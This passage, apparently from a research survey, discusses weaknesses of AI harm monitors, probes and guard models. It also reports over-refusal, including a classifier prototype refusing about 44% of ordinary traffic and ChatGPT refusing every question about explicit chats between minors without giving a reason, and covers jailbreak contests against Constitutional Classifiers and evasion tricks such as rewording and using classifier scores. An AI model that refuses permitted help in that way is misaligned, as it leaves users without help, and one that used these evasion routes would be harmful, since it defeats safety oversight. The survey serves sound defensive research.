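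The second study is good evidence that the probes responded to something other than harm, but it is less clear what. The cleaning instructions asked for replacements that looked or sounded like the originals, which can produce odd sentences. A probe trained only on normal text might classify odd sentences as harmful. Paraphrasing could remove the oddness along with the instructional pattern, so the recovery doesn't separate these explanations. Paraphrasing the harmful originals in the same way would have been a useful comparison. If the probes had classified those as harmless too, rephrasing would have been a way to evade them, and phrasing would also have been a cause of false alarms.

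The researchers also asked the language models directly whether requests were harmful, and the models answered correctly at least 96% of the time. The researchers concluded that the models understand harm but the probes fail to use that knowledge. However, the test used ordinary harmful and harmless datasets, on which a classifier based on word counts also does well. The cleaned requests would have been a harder and more informative test.

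### Training probes on harder contrasts

Almost any feature separates harmful requests from ordinary chat, so a probe trained on that contrast can do well without detecting harm. Several later studies therefore used harmless examples that closely resemble the harmful ones.

In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) assembled 450 pairs of requests, each with a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic and in a similar form. One might ask for help deploying malicious software and the other for help analysing it. Language models wrote the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed them by hand. He trained simple probes on five language models, using 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions, then tested the probes on 70 of the pairs without further training.

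On broad test data, the probes had an AUC of at least 0.996. On the 70 pairs, AUC fell to between 0.70 and 0.86. At the original thresholds, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones.

The probes had still learned something about harm, since they gave the harmful request the higher score in 83% to 93% of the pairs. But scores also varied with the topic, so a legitimate request about malware could score higher than a harmful request about something else. No single threshold worked well across topics. Even when Schwarz chose new thresholds using other pairs, the average of the two error rates was 23% to 33%.

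Training on the pairs largely solved the problem, raising AUC on held-out pairs to between 0.980 and 0.995 for the three language models that Schwarz tested this way. But classifiers that counted words or short strings of characters also reached about 0.95 after training on the same pairs. The wording must therefore still have correlated strongly with the label, perhaps through verbs associated with analysis or defence. The probes may have learned the difference between harmful and legitimate requests, or just a new and subtler set of cues.

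Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, separated the cues more precisely in probes that monitor AI agents for prompt injections. These probes are usually trained to distinguish the moment when an agent has just read an injection from other moments in the same attacked run, but the moments also differ in position and length. A classifier given seven numbers describing position and length, but no text or activations, reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98.

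They then built two kinds of harmless comparison for each attack. A clean twin was the same moment in a run without the injection. A look-alike had the attack's formatting but contained a harmless notice. The table shows the median share flagged across six language models, in applications that the probes had seen during training:

| Probe | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
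| Standard probe | 80% | 98% |
| New classifier, standard data | 59% | 95% |
| New classifier, with twins and look-alikes in training | 17% | 11% |

The middle row shows that most of the improvement came from the data. As designed, clean twins mainly reduced the probe's reliance on position and look-alikes mainly reduced its reliance on formatting, so both were needed to address the two cues.

The improvement carried over only partly to new applications. False alarms stayed low there, at 6% of clean twins and 10% of look-alikes, but at the default threshold the probe caught only 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95% for the standard probe. In familiar applications, the probe still flagged 49% of look-alikes in other attack formats, because its training data had included those formats only in real attacks.

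The new examples also helped a simple classifier that read only the text. In familiar applications, its false-alarm rate on look-alikes fell from 81% to 4%. With a threshold set on the training applications, the probe caught 82% of successful attacks in new applications, while the text classifier caught 38%. But when Kale and Vishwanath instead set the threshold on the new application's own traffic, the text classifier caught 87% and the probe 74%.

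Another approach changes what the language model is doing when the probe reads its activations. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added a short instruction after the user's message to classify the message, then read the activations at the end of that instruction. On datasets left out of training, this raised the average AUC by 3.8 points for a Llama model and 3.2 for a Gemma model, but by only 0.6 for a Qwen model whose AUC was already close to the maximum. An instruction to sort messages into two meaningless classes, A and B, worked about as well as one that named malicious and benign classes, so the gain didn't depend on attack vocabulary in the instruction. David and Fomin don't claim that the resulting probe detects harmfulness itself.

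Kramár and colleagues also trained Google's probes for Gemini on difficult harmless examples, including security questions that resembled attacks, such as requests to explain a past data breach, and multi-turn conversations about security that never became malicious. On new examples, their chosen probe raised false alarms on 6.7% of the questions and 11.5% of the conversations, compared with 14.1% and 19.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash working from a written instruction. But the probe missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, about twice as many as Flash. The study mainly compared probe designs, so it can't show how much the difficult examples contributed.

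Labeling each chunk of a transcript can also help. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, probes trained this way located harm more accurately than probes trained with one label for the whole transcript. The final probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks at a threshold chosen to flag at most 5% of harmless validation transcripts. It stops flagging when the model safely refuses, as a monitor should. Adding refusals to harmful chunks would show whether it stops because the harmful help has ended or only because of the language of refusal.

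### Searching for unknown cues

All these tests began with a cue someone already suspected. UNMASK, the method Ravuru and Srivastava used to find shortcuts in BERT and RoBERTa, searches for cues automatically. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a one-line program that returns true or false for any text, such as a check for negative words or for a sentence above a certain length. A second language model checks that each program matches its description, and the system merges near-duplicates.

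UNMASK next looks for patterns statistically associated with a label in one part of the data and keeps those that have the same association in another part. For the task of judging whether one sentence contradicts another, this reduced 625 candidates to ten.

UNMASK then tests the classifier itself, because an association in the data doesn't show that the classifier uses the cue. It first takes examples in which the cue points to the wrong label and checks whether the classifier chooses that label unusually often. If it does, a language model makes a small edit that removes the cue. The program confirms that the cue is gone, and another language model checks that the correct label hasn't changed. Failed edits go back for another attempt. UNMASK counts the cue as used if removing it significantly lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label.

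This step can reject cues that look important. In the data, the odds of a contradiction were about ten times as high when one pattern was present, but the edits did not confirm that either classifier used it. The pattern appeared in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to detect an effect.

UNMASK found ten cues in a test on toxic online comments, which is closer to conversation monitoring. Six of the cues included words for groups such as Muslims or Black people. Removing a cue lowered BERT's estimated probability that a comment was toxic by 24 to 67 percentage points. These figures overstate the effect of individual cues, because the edits removed several at once when they appeared together. The largest drop came from removing derogatory words, which may have also removed some of the toxicity. In a separate audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct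 label.

The same programs can help repair a classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava used them to select balanced sets of toxic and harmless comments with and without each cue, then retrained only BERT's final layer. They measured accuracy separately for toxic and harmless comments that mentioned each of eight identity groups. Accuracy in the worst of these 16 categories rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

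Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search on a collection of preferred and rejected chatbot answers. In the collection's safety section, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161. This was the same cue that misled WildGuard, and the search found it without anyone suggesting it, though there was no classifier to test here.

UNMASK can find only cues that a short program can express, so it misses differences in topic or general style. Ravuru and Srivastava applied it to sentences, comments, reviews and chatbot answers, not to long conversations. On grooming data, it might quickly find cues that identify a particular website, but a program that recognises an adult gradually isolating a child would be much harder to write.

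Finding a cue also doesn't guarantee that removing it will help. David and Fomin point out that in the earlier tests that left out whole datasets, dataset-specific shortcuts did not account for the drop in performance on unfamiliar datasets. Feng and colleagues may have had more success because they selected components by their effect on the mistaken verdicts.

### How often the weakness matters

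A controlled edit measures what happens when a cue is present or absent, but not how often that occurs in real traffic. For refusals, the expected effect is

additional misses = share of harmful answers that contain a refusal × failure rate on those answers

In GR-Train, 0.55% of harmful answers had a refusal label. If real traffic had the same share and WildGuard failed on 37.7% of those answers, the shortcut would cause it to miss about 2 more harmful answers in every 1,000. This figure is only an illustration, because GR-Train is a training set rather than a sample of traffic. If every harmful answer contained a refusal, WildGuard would miss 377 more in every 1,000, assuming each answer contained whichever of the three refusals works best against WildGuard.

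The true figure depends on how often chatbots mix refusals with harmful content, and on whether users can make them do so. The chatbot writes the answer, so a user has less control over this cue than over the wording of a prompt. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks may not reflect the variety of real use.

Passing such a test is also limited evidence of robustness. The guards trained on Aegis2 data did well against three refusals, but they may still depend on cues that nobody has tested.

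None of these studies edited a grooming conversation. A developer could test a grooming detector by changing the slang in a chat or removing its opening greetings, using neutral edits of the same size as controls. Checking that the harm was still there would take more work than it did for the refusals, where the harmful answer remained word for word. In grooming, the harm often lies in how the messages relate to one another, so a specialist would have to read the whole edited chat.

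## What false alarms on harmless conversations show

A monitor that responds to certain words instead of conduct is likely to flag harmless conversations that contain those words and miss harmful conversations that don't. Both mistakes then have the same cause, but the false alarms are easier to study because researchers need only harmless conversations to find them.

A false alarm doesn't prove that a monitor relies on words, though. A low threshold produces false alarms whatever the monitor responds to, and some harmless conversations resemble harmful ones in behaviour as well as vocabulary. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) tested a detector on 76 harmless conversations written to resemble the start of a scam. It flagged five of them, or 6.6%, compared with 2.7% of ordinary harmless dialogues. Its main weakness was conversations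 in which strangers kept chatting after a wrong-number message. At that point, a friendly stranger and a scammer may be doing the same thing. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) found the opposite error, with language models, including GPT-5, having trouble recognising wrong-number scams.

A more informative test uses harmless texts that contain alarming words and harmful texts that don't, then checks which group the monitor scores higher.

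### Harmless look-alikes in eleven languages

In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) ran a test of this kind on hate speech. They used HateCheck, a public set of English test sentences, and its multilingual successor, which covers ten more languages with sentences that native speakers wrote or checked.

HateCheck includes pairs of sentences that use the same word differently. In one pair, "queer" appears in an insult and in a sentence about fighting for queer rights. In another, a swear word expresses hostility to women in one sentence and enthusiasm for an idea in the other. Four detectors tested on HateCheck in 2021 judged harmless swearing almost perfectly but were right on only about 18% to 40% of reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves in solidarity. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that the detectors had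 seen plenty of harmless swearing in training but few reclaimed slurs.

Their own test compared two larger groups of sentences instead of matched pairs. The harmless group had 882 to 973 sentences per language and included swearing, neutral mentions of minorities, and replies that quoted hateful remarks to condemn them. The hateful group had 138 to 145 sentences per language, none with slurs, swearing or open insults. Most of the alarming words were therefore in the harmless group, so a detector that relied only on them could do worse than chance.

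They tested a word list, an encoder-based toxicity classifier trained on several languages, and three guard models: a small and a larger Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard, which was trained for 17 languages. The table gives AUC for the classifier and guard models. The word list and the human annotators produced only yes-or-no labels, so their figures are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful sentences flagged and the share of harmless sentences passed. On both measures, 0.5 is chance.

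| Language | Native-speaker annotators | PolyGuard 7B | Qwen3Guard 8B | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Toxicity classifier | Word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Mandarin | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Spanish | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Italian | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Dutch | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
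| German | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Portuguese | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| French | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Polish | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Arabic | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

In 51 of the 55 combinations of detector and language, the detector did reliably worse than the annotators. Three of the four exceptions are the guard models in French, where the annotators labeled 55% of the harmless sentences hateful. The fourth is PolyGuard in Dutch, where the gap was small enough to be due to chance. English annotators had an advantage because HateCheck includes only sentences on which most annotators agreed with the official label.

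The next table gives the two kinds of error at each detector's usual setting, with the share of harmless sentences flagged first and the share of hateful sentences missed second:

| Detector | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 53% / 61% | 4% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 52% / 42% | 44% / 52% | 58% / 19% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 41% / 15% | 43% / 50% | 23% / 72% |
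| Qwen3Guard 8B | 26% / 9% | 29% / 63% | 20% / 77% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 61% / 1% | 69% / 16% | 57% / 40% |

The word list gives the clearest evidence of a shared cause. In languages where it covered more vocabulary, it raised more false alarms and missed less hate (a correlation of −0.91). It caught hate mostly by matching names of groups, such as "gay" and "black", and the same words caused false alarms. When Sabadin and colleagues stopped filtering very common words out of the list, false alarms in English rose to 70% and misses fell to 46%.

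The list's Hindi entries are in Devanagari script, so the list matched nothing in the Hindi sentences, which were written in Latin letters. It therefore raised no false alarms in Hindi, and reporting only false alarms would make Hindi speakers look the best treated. The guard models also flagged the fewest harmless sentences in Hindi, but they missed the most hate in that language.

Sabadin and colleagues conclude that all five detectors still judge largely by form. Their conclusion is convincing for the word list and the toxicity classifier, but less so for the two larger guard models. Those models score an AUC above 0.8 on a test where most of the alarming words are in the harmless sentences, which suggests that they recognise a good deal of meaning. They may fall short of people partly because their developers built them to judge requests to chatbots under a broad safety policy, which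 may treat a quoted hateful remark differently from HateCheck.

The paper also presents Arabic as the language in which PolyGuard most often misses harm and most often flags harmless text. The high miss rate is well supported. The claim about false alarms is weaker, because PolyGuard's false alarm rates varied no more across languages than they would by chance. If a detector had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages and were tested on 100 sentences per language, its best and worst measured error rates would still differ by about nine percentage points on average.

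The study didn't test whether detectors that judge behaviour do better. All three authors have roles at Tuteliq, a company that develops such detectors, so they have an interest in the answer. They know of no public grooming dataset that matches harmless messages with harmful ones. As an example of such a match, they imagine a message asking a 13-year-old not to tell their mother about a chat. The same words might come from an unknown adult trying to isolate the child or from an older sibling planning a surprise present.

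### Ordinary chats judged for grooming

*Not Everything Is Online Grooming* (Prosser and Edwards, 2024) tested general language models on chats that contained no grooming. The models (ChatGPT 3.5 and 4, Gemini, Claude 3 Opus, LLaMA 2 and Mistral 7B) are now several generations old, so the results are historical. Four of the eight chat excerpts were between adults and four were between minors, and half of each group contained explicit sexual content. Prosser and Edwards asked the models whether each participant was at risk, whether they were at risk of grooming, and what advice the model would give that participant. With repeats, this produced 3,840 answers.

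Scores for the risk assessments ranged from +2, for a well-argued finding of no grooming, to −2, for a definite finding with harmful reasoning. Merely naming grooming in the question lowered the scores. LLaMA 2's average fell from 2 to −0.5 on one innocuous chat between minors, and Claude 3 Opus's fell from 1 to −1 on another. The conversations hadn't changed, so the question made the models more likely to find grooming.

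The models also supported their findings with weak or invented evidence. Claude 3 Opus treated a girl's liking for Justin Bieber as a sign that she sought male approval. In repeated runs on the same chat, it sometimes accused one participant and sometimes the other. Sexual vocabulary alone does not explain these mistakes. The errors on innocuous chats are the clearest, because a platform would have good reason to act on sexual messages between minors even if neither was grooming the other.

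Newer models do better in related tests but still make both kinds of error. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combines about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. The items cover toxic language, immoral acts and harmful chatbot requests, but not grooming specifically.

| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% | 21% |
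| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10% | 19% |

R1-Distill, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason before answering, raised far fewer false alarms than the original model on the same items but missed more harm. Much of the original model's over-flagging therefore came from a general tendency to flag, not just from the words in the items.

### What sets off a false flag

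In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how many false flags offensive words could explain. They gave GPT-4o 30,000 comments from news websites that human annotators had judged harmless. It flagged 49% of the comments with an insult, slur or swear word and 5.6% of the rest. But 70% of the false flags were on comments without such words, because those comments were far more common.

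To investigate these other cases, Wang and colleagues asked three models to imagine who had written each short comment and in what situation. The imagined situations involved debates, conspiracy theories or politics more often when the models had wrongly flagged the comment than when they had correctly passed it. This is only an association, and a scenario that a model writes afterwards may not reflect why it flagged the comment.

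They then ran a controlled test on 5,000 harmless comments, adding an introduction that attributed each one to a politician, a colleague, a Democrat, a Republican or "someone". With GPT-3.5, the false alarm rate was 0.98% for "someone", 1.36% for a Democrat and 2.14% for a Republican. The Republican label also had the larger effect on GPT-4 and Llama-3.1, though it added only about 0.2 and 1.1 percentage points respectively. Political framing can therefore change verdicts, but it explains few of the false alarms.

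Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, read through a sample of errors by their own small guard model. The model had flagged a question about charging people for a newsletter as a crime, probably because of the word "charge". It had also flagged the fragment "Her email inbox", which gave it almost no context, as a privacy violation. The same model missed harmful requests set inside long fictional stories. We can't tell from this sample how common each cause is. *SelfGuard* (2026), which presents a detector for prompts that combine text and images, reports a false alarm rate of 18% on harmless prompts with safety-related wording, the highest of its three groups of difficult harmless prompts.

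Some apparent errors come from the benchmarks' labels. Zaratiana and colleagues found that benchmarks had labelled a request for a hit man and a question about a fatal dose as safe, and that one had labelled a request for the driving licence number of Frodo Baggins, a fictional character, as unsafe. Other doubtful labels were on fragments such as "Yes, that is the one". Annotators had apparently judged these with the whole conversation in view, but the model received them alone.

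Zaratiana and colleagues infer that their model's true false alarm rate is lower than the benchmarks suggest. But they reviewed only cases where the model and the label disagreed. If a label was wrong and the model made the same mistake, they would not have found it, so their review could only improve the model's apparent performance. Label errors also vary between benchmarks. Hu had two recent language models relabel 150 items without showing them the original labels, and both sets of new labels closely matched the originals (kappa of 0.87 and 0.89).

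### Catching disguised harm and who bears the cost

A monitor that relies on words tends to give disguised harm low scores. An operator can catch more of it by lowering the threshold, but the monitor will then flag more harmless conversations too. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* measured this by setting a detector's threshold to catch 90% of harmful conversations. The detector flagged 11.6% of about 1,000 ordinary chatbot conversations when the harmful ones kept their original wording. Catching 90% of paraphrased harmful conversations required a lower threshold, which raised the false alarm rate to 20.0%. The test excluded chats with known unsafe keywords, so those keywords can't explain the false alarms.

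The small Qwen3Guard offers a similar choice, because it labels texts safe, controversial or unsafe. Sabadin and colleagues counted only "unsafe" as a flag. If they had counted "controversial" too, the model would have flagged 78% to 85% of the harmless sentences in ten of the eleven languages. GLiGuard's developers tried adding rules that could change a verdict only from safe to unsafe. Together, the rules raised F1 from 95.8 to 99.3 on one benchmark of mostly harmful prompts, but lowered it from 73.0 to 66.9 on another with more borderline prompts.

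A better detector can partly avoid this trade-off by scoring harmful conversations higher than harmless ones. In the *Stateful Guardrails* test, a version trained to ignore surface features specific to each type of conversation raised no false alarms at either threshold.

With weaker detectors, the same threshold can affect groups very differently. The toxicity classifier's typical score for a harmless sentence was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so a threshold of 0.5 passed most harmless French sentences and flagged most harmless Portuguese ones. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Maarten Sap and colleagues, in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was written in African American English. When the researchers told human annotators the likely dialect of a tweet, the annotators were less likely to call it offensive. Some of the bias therefore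 came from the labels, and changing only the threshold would not remove it.

Raising the threshold for one dialect would reduce false alarms for its speakers, but it would also weaken their protection from abuse in that dialect. Developers therefore need to report both false alarms and missed abuse for each group. They should also check conversations about politics, sex and other sensitive subjects separately, since the average false alarm rate can be low even when false alarms are common on those subjects.

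False alarms and misses often harm different people. A false alarm can expose private messages, lead a platform to treat an innocent person as an offender, or cut an isolated teenager off from a friend. *YouthSafe* (2025) argues that misses matter more in youth safety because nobody intervenes. Prosser and Edwards put more weight on young people's autonomy and warn that unexplained refusals can keep children from getting help. ChatGPT refused every question about the explicit chats between minors, without giving a reason or suggesting another source of advice.

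Harmless conversations far outnumber harmful ones on most services, so lowering the threshold for flagging mainly affects people who have done nothing wrong. Human review can protect some of them, but reviewers who see only the model's low-confidence cases will miss its confident mistakes. On harmless items, Llama-3.1-8B's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 73 percentage points, so many of its false flags would not have reached such a reviewer.

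## What deliberate evasion tests of text classifiers and chatbot safeguards found

Controlled edits and false alarms can reveal which cues a monitor uses. A deliberate evasion test also measures how much work it takes to exploit them. The result depends heavily on the test conditions. If nobody evades the monitor, it may be strong, or the test may not have challenged it enough.

Testers waste less time when they know how a monitor works. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the company let testers from two government institutes see its classifiers' scores. With a score, a tester can tell whether the latest change moved the text closer to the threshold, which a refusal alone doesn't reveal. Ordinary users can't see these scores, so the tests are better evidence about well-informed opponents than about the public.

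The number of attempts also matters. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by a security startup, gives the chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards. In November 2026, for requests about chemical weapons, this was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If each attempt had the same independent chance p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

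1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would pass 50% after 50 attempts on the first model and after 12 on the second. Real attempts aren't independent. Testers learn from their failures, which helps them, but some requests may fail however often they try.

As with controlled edits, someone also has to check that the text that got through is still harmful.

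Test results also depend on whether each side can respond to the other. A test against a monitor that never changes overstates an attacker's chances, because a company can study failed attempts, close accounts and retrain its monitor. Testing a new monitor on attacks devised against an older one understates those chances, because nobody has yet looked for the new monitor's own weaknesses.

### Early tests and repairs

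In 2017, Hosseini and colleagues tested Perspective, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity, on sample phrases from its own website. Slight alterations that left the insults readable lowered their scores to the level of harmless phrases. Perspective also gave high scores to phrases that denied an insult. Both errors suggest that it responded to particular words, but the test used too few phrases to show how common the problem was.

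In a broader test in 2018, Gröndahl and colleagues rebuilt seven hate-speech classifiers from earlier research and found that simple automatic changes to the text could get past all of them. The classifiers also did well only on the type of data they were trained on, and the choice of data and labels mattered more than the classifier's design. The two weaknesses are related, since a classifier that depends on the wording of one dataset will have trouble when the wording changes, whether or not anyone changes it on purpose.

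TextFooler, a program published by Jin and colleagues in 2020, automated the search for alterations that fool a classifier and cut BERT's accuracy to below 20% on five collections of reviews and news articles. Later that year, Morris and colleagues examined the altered texts and found that many had changed in meaning, which weakens that result. When they set stricter requirements for meaning and grammar, TextFooler's success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points.

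Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote the test sentences in *HateCheck* themselves and had annotators check them. They based their 29 tests, each aimed at one ability, on earlier research and interviews with civil society groups. They found serious weaknesses in both academic and commercial detectors. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) kept most of the tests and adapted those on spelling to the Arabic and Mandarin scripts. A fixed set of sentences is good for comparing detectors on known weaknesses, but it can't reveal new ones.

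The simplest repair is to normalise each text, or convert it to a standard form, before the classifier reads it. This handles the variations that the developer anticipated. Character-level models need less anticipation because they work from letters instead of a fixed vocabulary, so an unfamiliar spelling still resembles the familiar one. Gröndahl and colleagues found them consistently harder to evade than word-based models, and in 2022 Google researchers described a new version of Perspective built on a character-level model. Both repairs address variations in how people write a word, so neither helps much when someone expresses the same meaning in different words.

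Adversarial training can help classifiers detect harmful texts that have been reworded. Developers add altered harmful texts to the training data, still labeled "harmful", so that the classifier learns to ignore the alterations. This works best against alterations like those in the training data. In Gröndahl and colleagues' tests, adversarial training made attacks succeed less often but did not stop them all.

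### Training a classifier from written rules

Adversarial training needs many varied examples. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used language models to write them. Their classifiers guard Anthropic's chatbot Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The work starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of forbidden and permitted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, while the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household products. The permitted list is used to produce harmless examples that share vocabulary with the harmful ones. Without these examples, a classifier could do well by flagging any mention of chemistry.

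A language model without safety training then writes requests in every category, with harmful and harmless answers. A second model removes refusals, which avoids a flaw that Feng and colleagues found in other training sets, where refusals appeared almost exclusively among the harmless answers. The developers then use models to translate and rephrase the examples, or to rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and another program generates new attacks. To limit false alarms, they also add ordinary questions collected by contractors. Because these questions come from a different source, they could introduce cues of their own.

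The first system had two classifiers, both fine-tuned language models. One read the user's prompt. The other read Claude's answer as it appeared and, after every token, estimated whether the complete answer would be harmful. In the later part of training, its score after t tokens was the highest estimate so far:

score = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₜ)

This suits a live chatbot, which can't take back text the user has already seen. The system stops the answer as soon as an estimate passes the threshold. A later version blocked 96.7% of 10,000 attacks in an automated test, but in 1.17% of all the attacks, some harmful information appeared before it stopped the answer.

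### Thousands of hours of attempts

To test the prototype, Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one approach that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a subject. They set ten questions about dangerous weapons and paid less for approaches that got answers to only some of them. They invited 405 people and explained to them how the system was built, and about 183 took an active part. For most of the programme, participants could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Their own reports helped to calibrate this estimate, so it may be too high.

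A language model graded each answer against points taken from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as that model's answer. None of the 113 submitted reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as those of the model without safeguards, no report passed on more than five questions.

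This was a strong result, but the prototype was too restrictive to sell. It refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic because its developers had put robustness ahead of everything else, and a monitor that blocks that much should be hard to evade.

Sharma and colleagues also ran a sample of the participants' prompts on models with fewer safeguards. Even the model without safety training gave a harmful answer to only about 16% of them, probably because participants had altered the questions to get them past the classifiers. The rate was 14% with ordinary safety training, 2% when the prompt classifier was added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The classifiers therefore stopped most of the attempts that could have worked. Some of the top reports also scored well by exploiting the grading, for example with very long answers that collected points without being much use.

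The team then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. In an automated test on chemical weapons, it cut the share of successful attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, which was not statistically significant, and added 23.7% to the computation required. These figures don't come from the 4,720 hours of testing, in which participants attacked the prototype. The automated attacks couldn't adapt to the classifiers, and the team had used its attack collection to choose the thresholds, which may make 4.4% slightly optimistic.

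Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public demonstration in which people attacked a guarded model. Over a week in February 2025, 339 participants spent a total of about 3,700 hours trying to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days. Four participants then did, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline universal one.

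The conditions favoured the participants in two ways. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, and participants learned from an automatic grader whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to test them. But a real attacker can take longer than a week.

Simon Willison, a software developer, was disappointed that the first contest made a single universal jailbreak its goal, because an approach that works on some of the questions would also reveal a gap. Sharma and colleagues chose this goal because making a weapon takes many steps and a novice needs reliable help with most of them. In their simplified model, a novice completes a step with probability 0.95 when the answer is fully detailed and 0.5 when it has half the detail. Going by their most successful participant, they assumed full detail on 60% of steps and half the detail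 on the rest:

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77 per step

The chance of finishing a 50-step process is 0.77⁵⁰, or about 2 in a million, with the classifiers and 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, without them. This assumes that the steps are independent and that nobody gets a second try, but the paper acknowledges that real users could ask follow-up questions. For someone who already knows most of the process and needs help with only two steps, the same formula gives 59% with the classifiers and 90% without. Willison's objection is therefore strongest for users with some expertise.

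### Reading the answer together with the prompt

Further testing showed that the two-classifier system could miss an exchange that was clearly harmful when someone read both the prompt and the answer, because each classifier read only one of them. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt and then reads the answer in the context of the prompt as the model writes it.

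Cunningham and colleagues also measured how much evasion reduced the model's performance. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% under one kind of attack and 49% under another. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may therefore get much worse answers, though the researchers expect that attackers could find attacks that reduce performance less.

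The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the old pair, so the next version used a cascade. A model about a third of the size read every exchange and passed roughly 10% of them to the larger classifier. Kramár and colleagues trace the idea to a 2001 system for finding objects in images, in which a first stage that took little compute discarded most regions containing no object.

In the final version, an activation probe does the first reading. Training it poses a problem, because the label applies to the whole exchange while the probe gives a score at every token. A harmful exchange can begin harmlessly, and the probe shouldn't learn to flag the opening. Cunningham and colleagues first average the scores over 16 tokens, so that one alarming word can't decide the result. They then weight the training error at token t by

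wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) ÷ Σ exp(z̄ₛ)

where z̄ₜ is the averaged score at that token and the sum runs over all the tokens. Tokens with high scores count most. The probe can therefore give the harmless opening a low score at little cost, but it pays heavily for a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange.

On about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier human testing, attacks got past this probe about 1.4% of the time, nearly as low a rate as the separate small classifier's. The probe raised more false alarms on harmless science questions than the classifier did. The two tended to rate different exchanges as most suspicious, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. However, because the attacks were already recorded, nobody could adapt them to the probe.

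The complete system sends about 5.5% of exchanges from the probe to the classifier, and judges those by

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The table compares the four systems. A serious find is an approach that got a system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Serious finds | Testers' attempts | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Real traffic refused |
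|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. They had found four against the first system and one against the exchange classifier after 100 hours. They found none against the cascade of two classifiers, but experts working outside the contest did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

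Most of these counts are too small to rank the systems. Even if the exchange classifier were no harder to evade than the first system, there would be about a one in four chance of it having two or fewer of their 15 combined finds. The evidence is better for the three later systems combined, which had 8 finds in 993,000 attempts. A difference that large from the first system would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. But the contests also changed for the last two systems, whose testers had practice questions with the grading criteria, higher rewards and four new questions to answer. The reduction in cost is much more certain than the gain in robustness.

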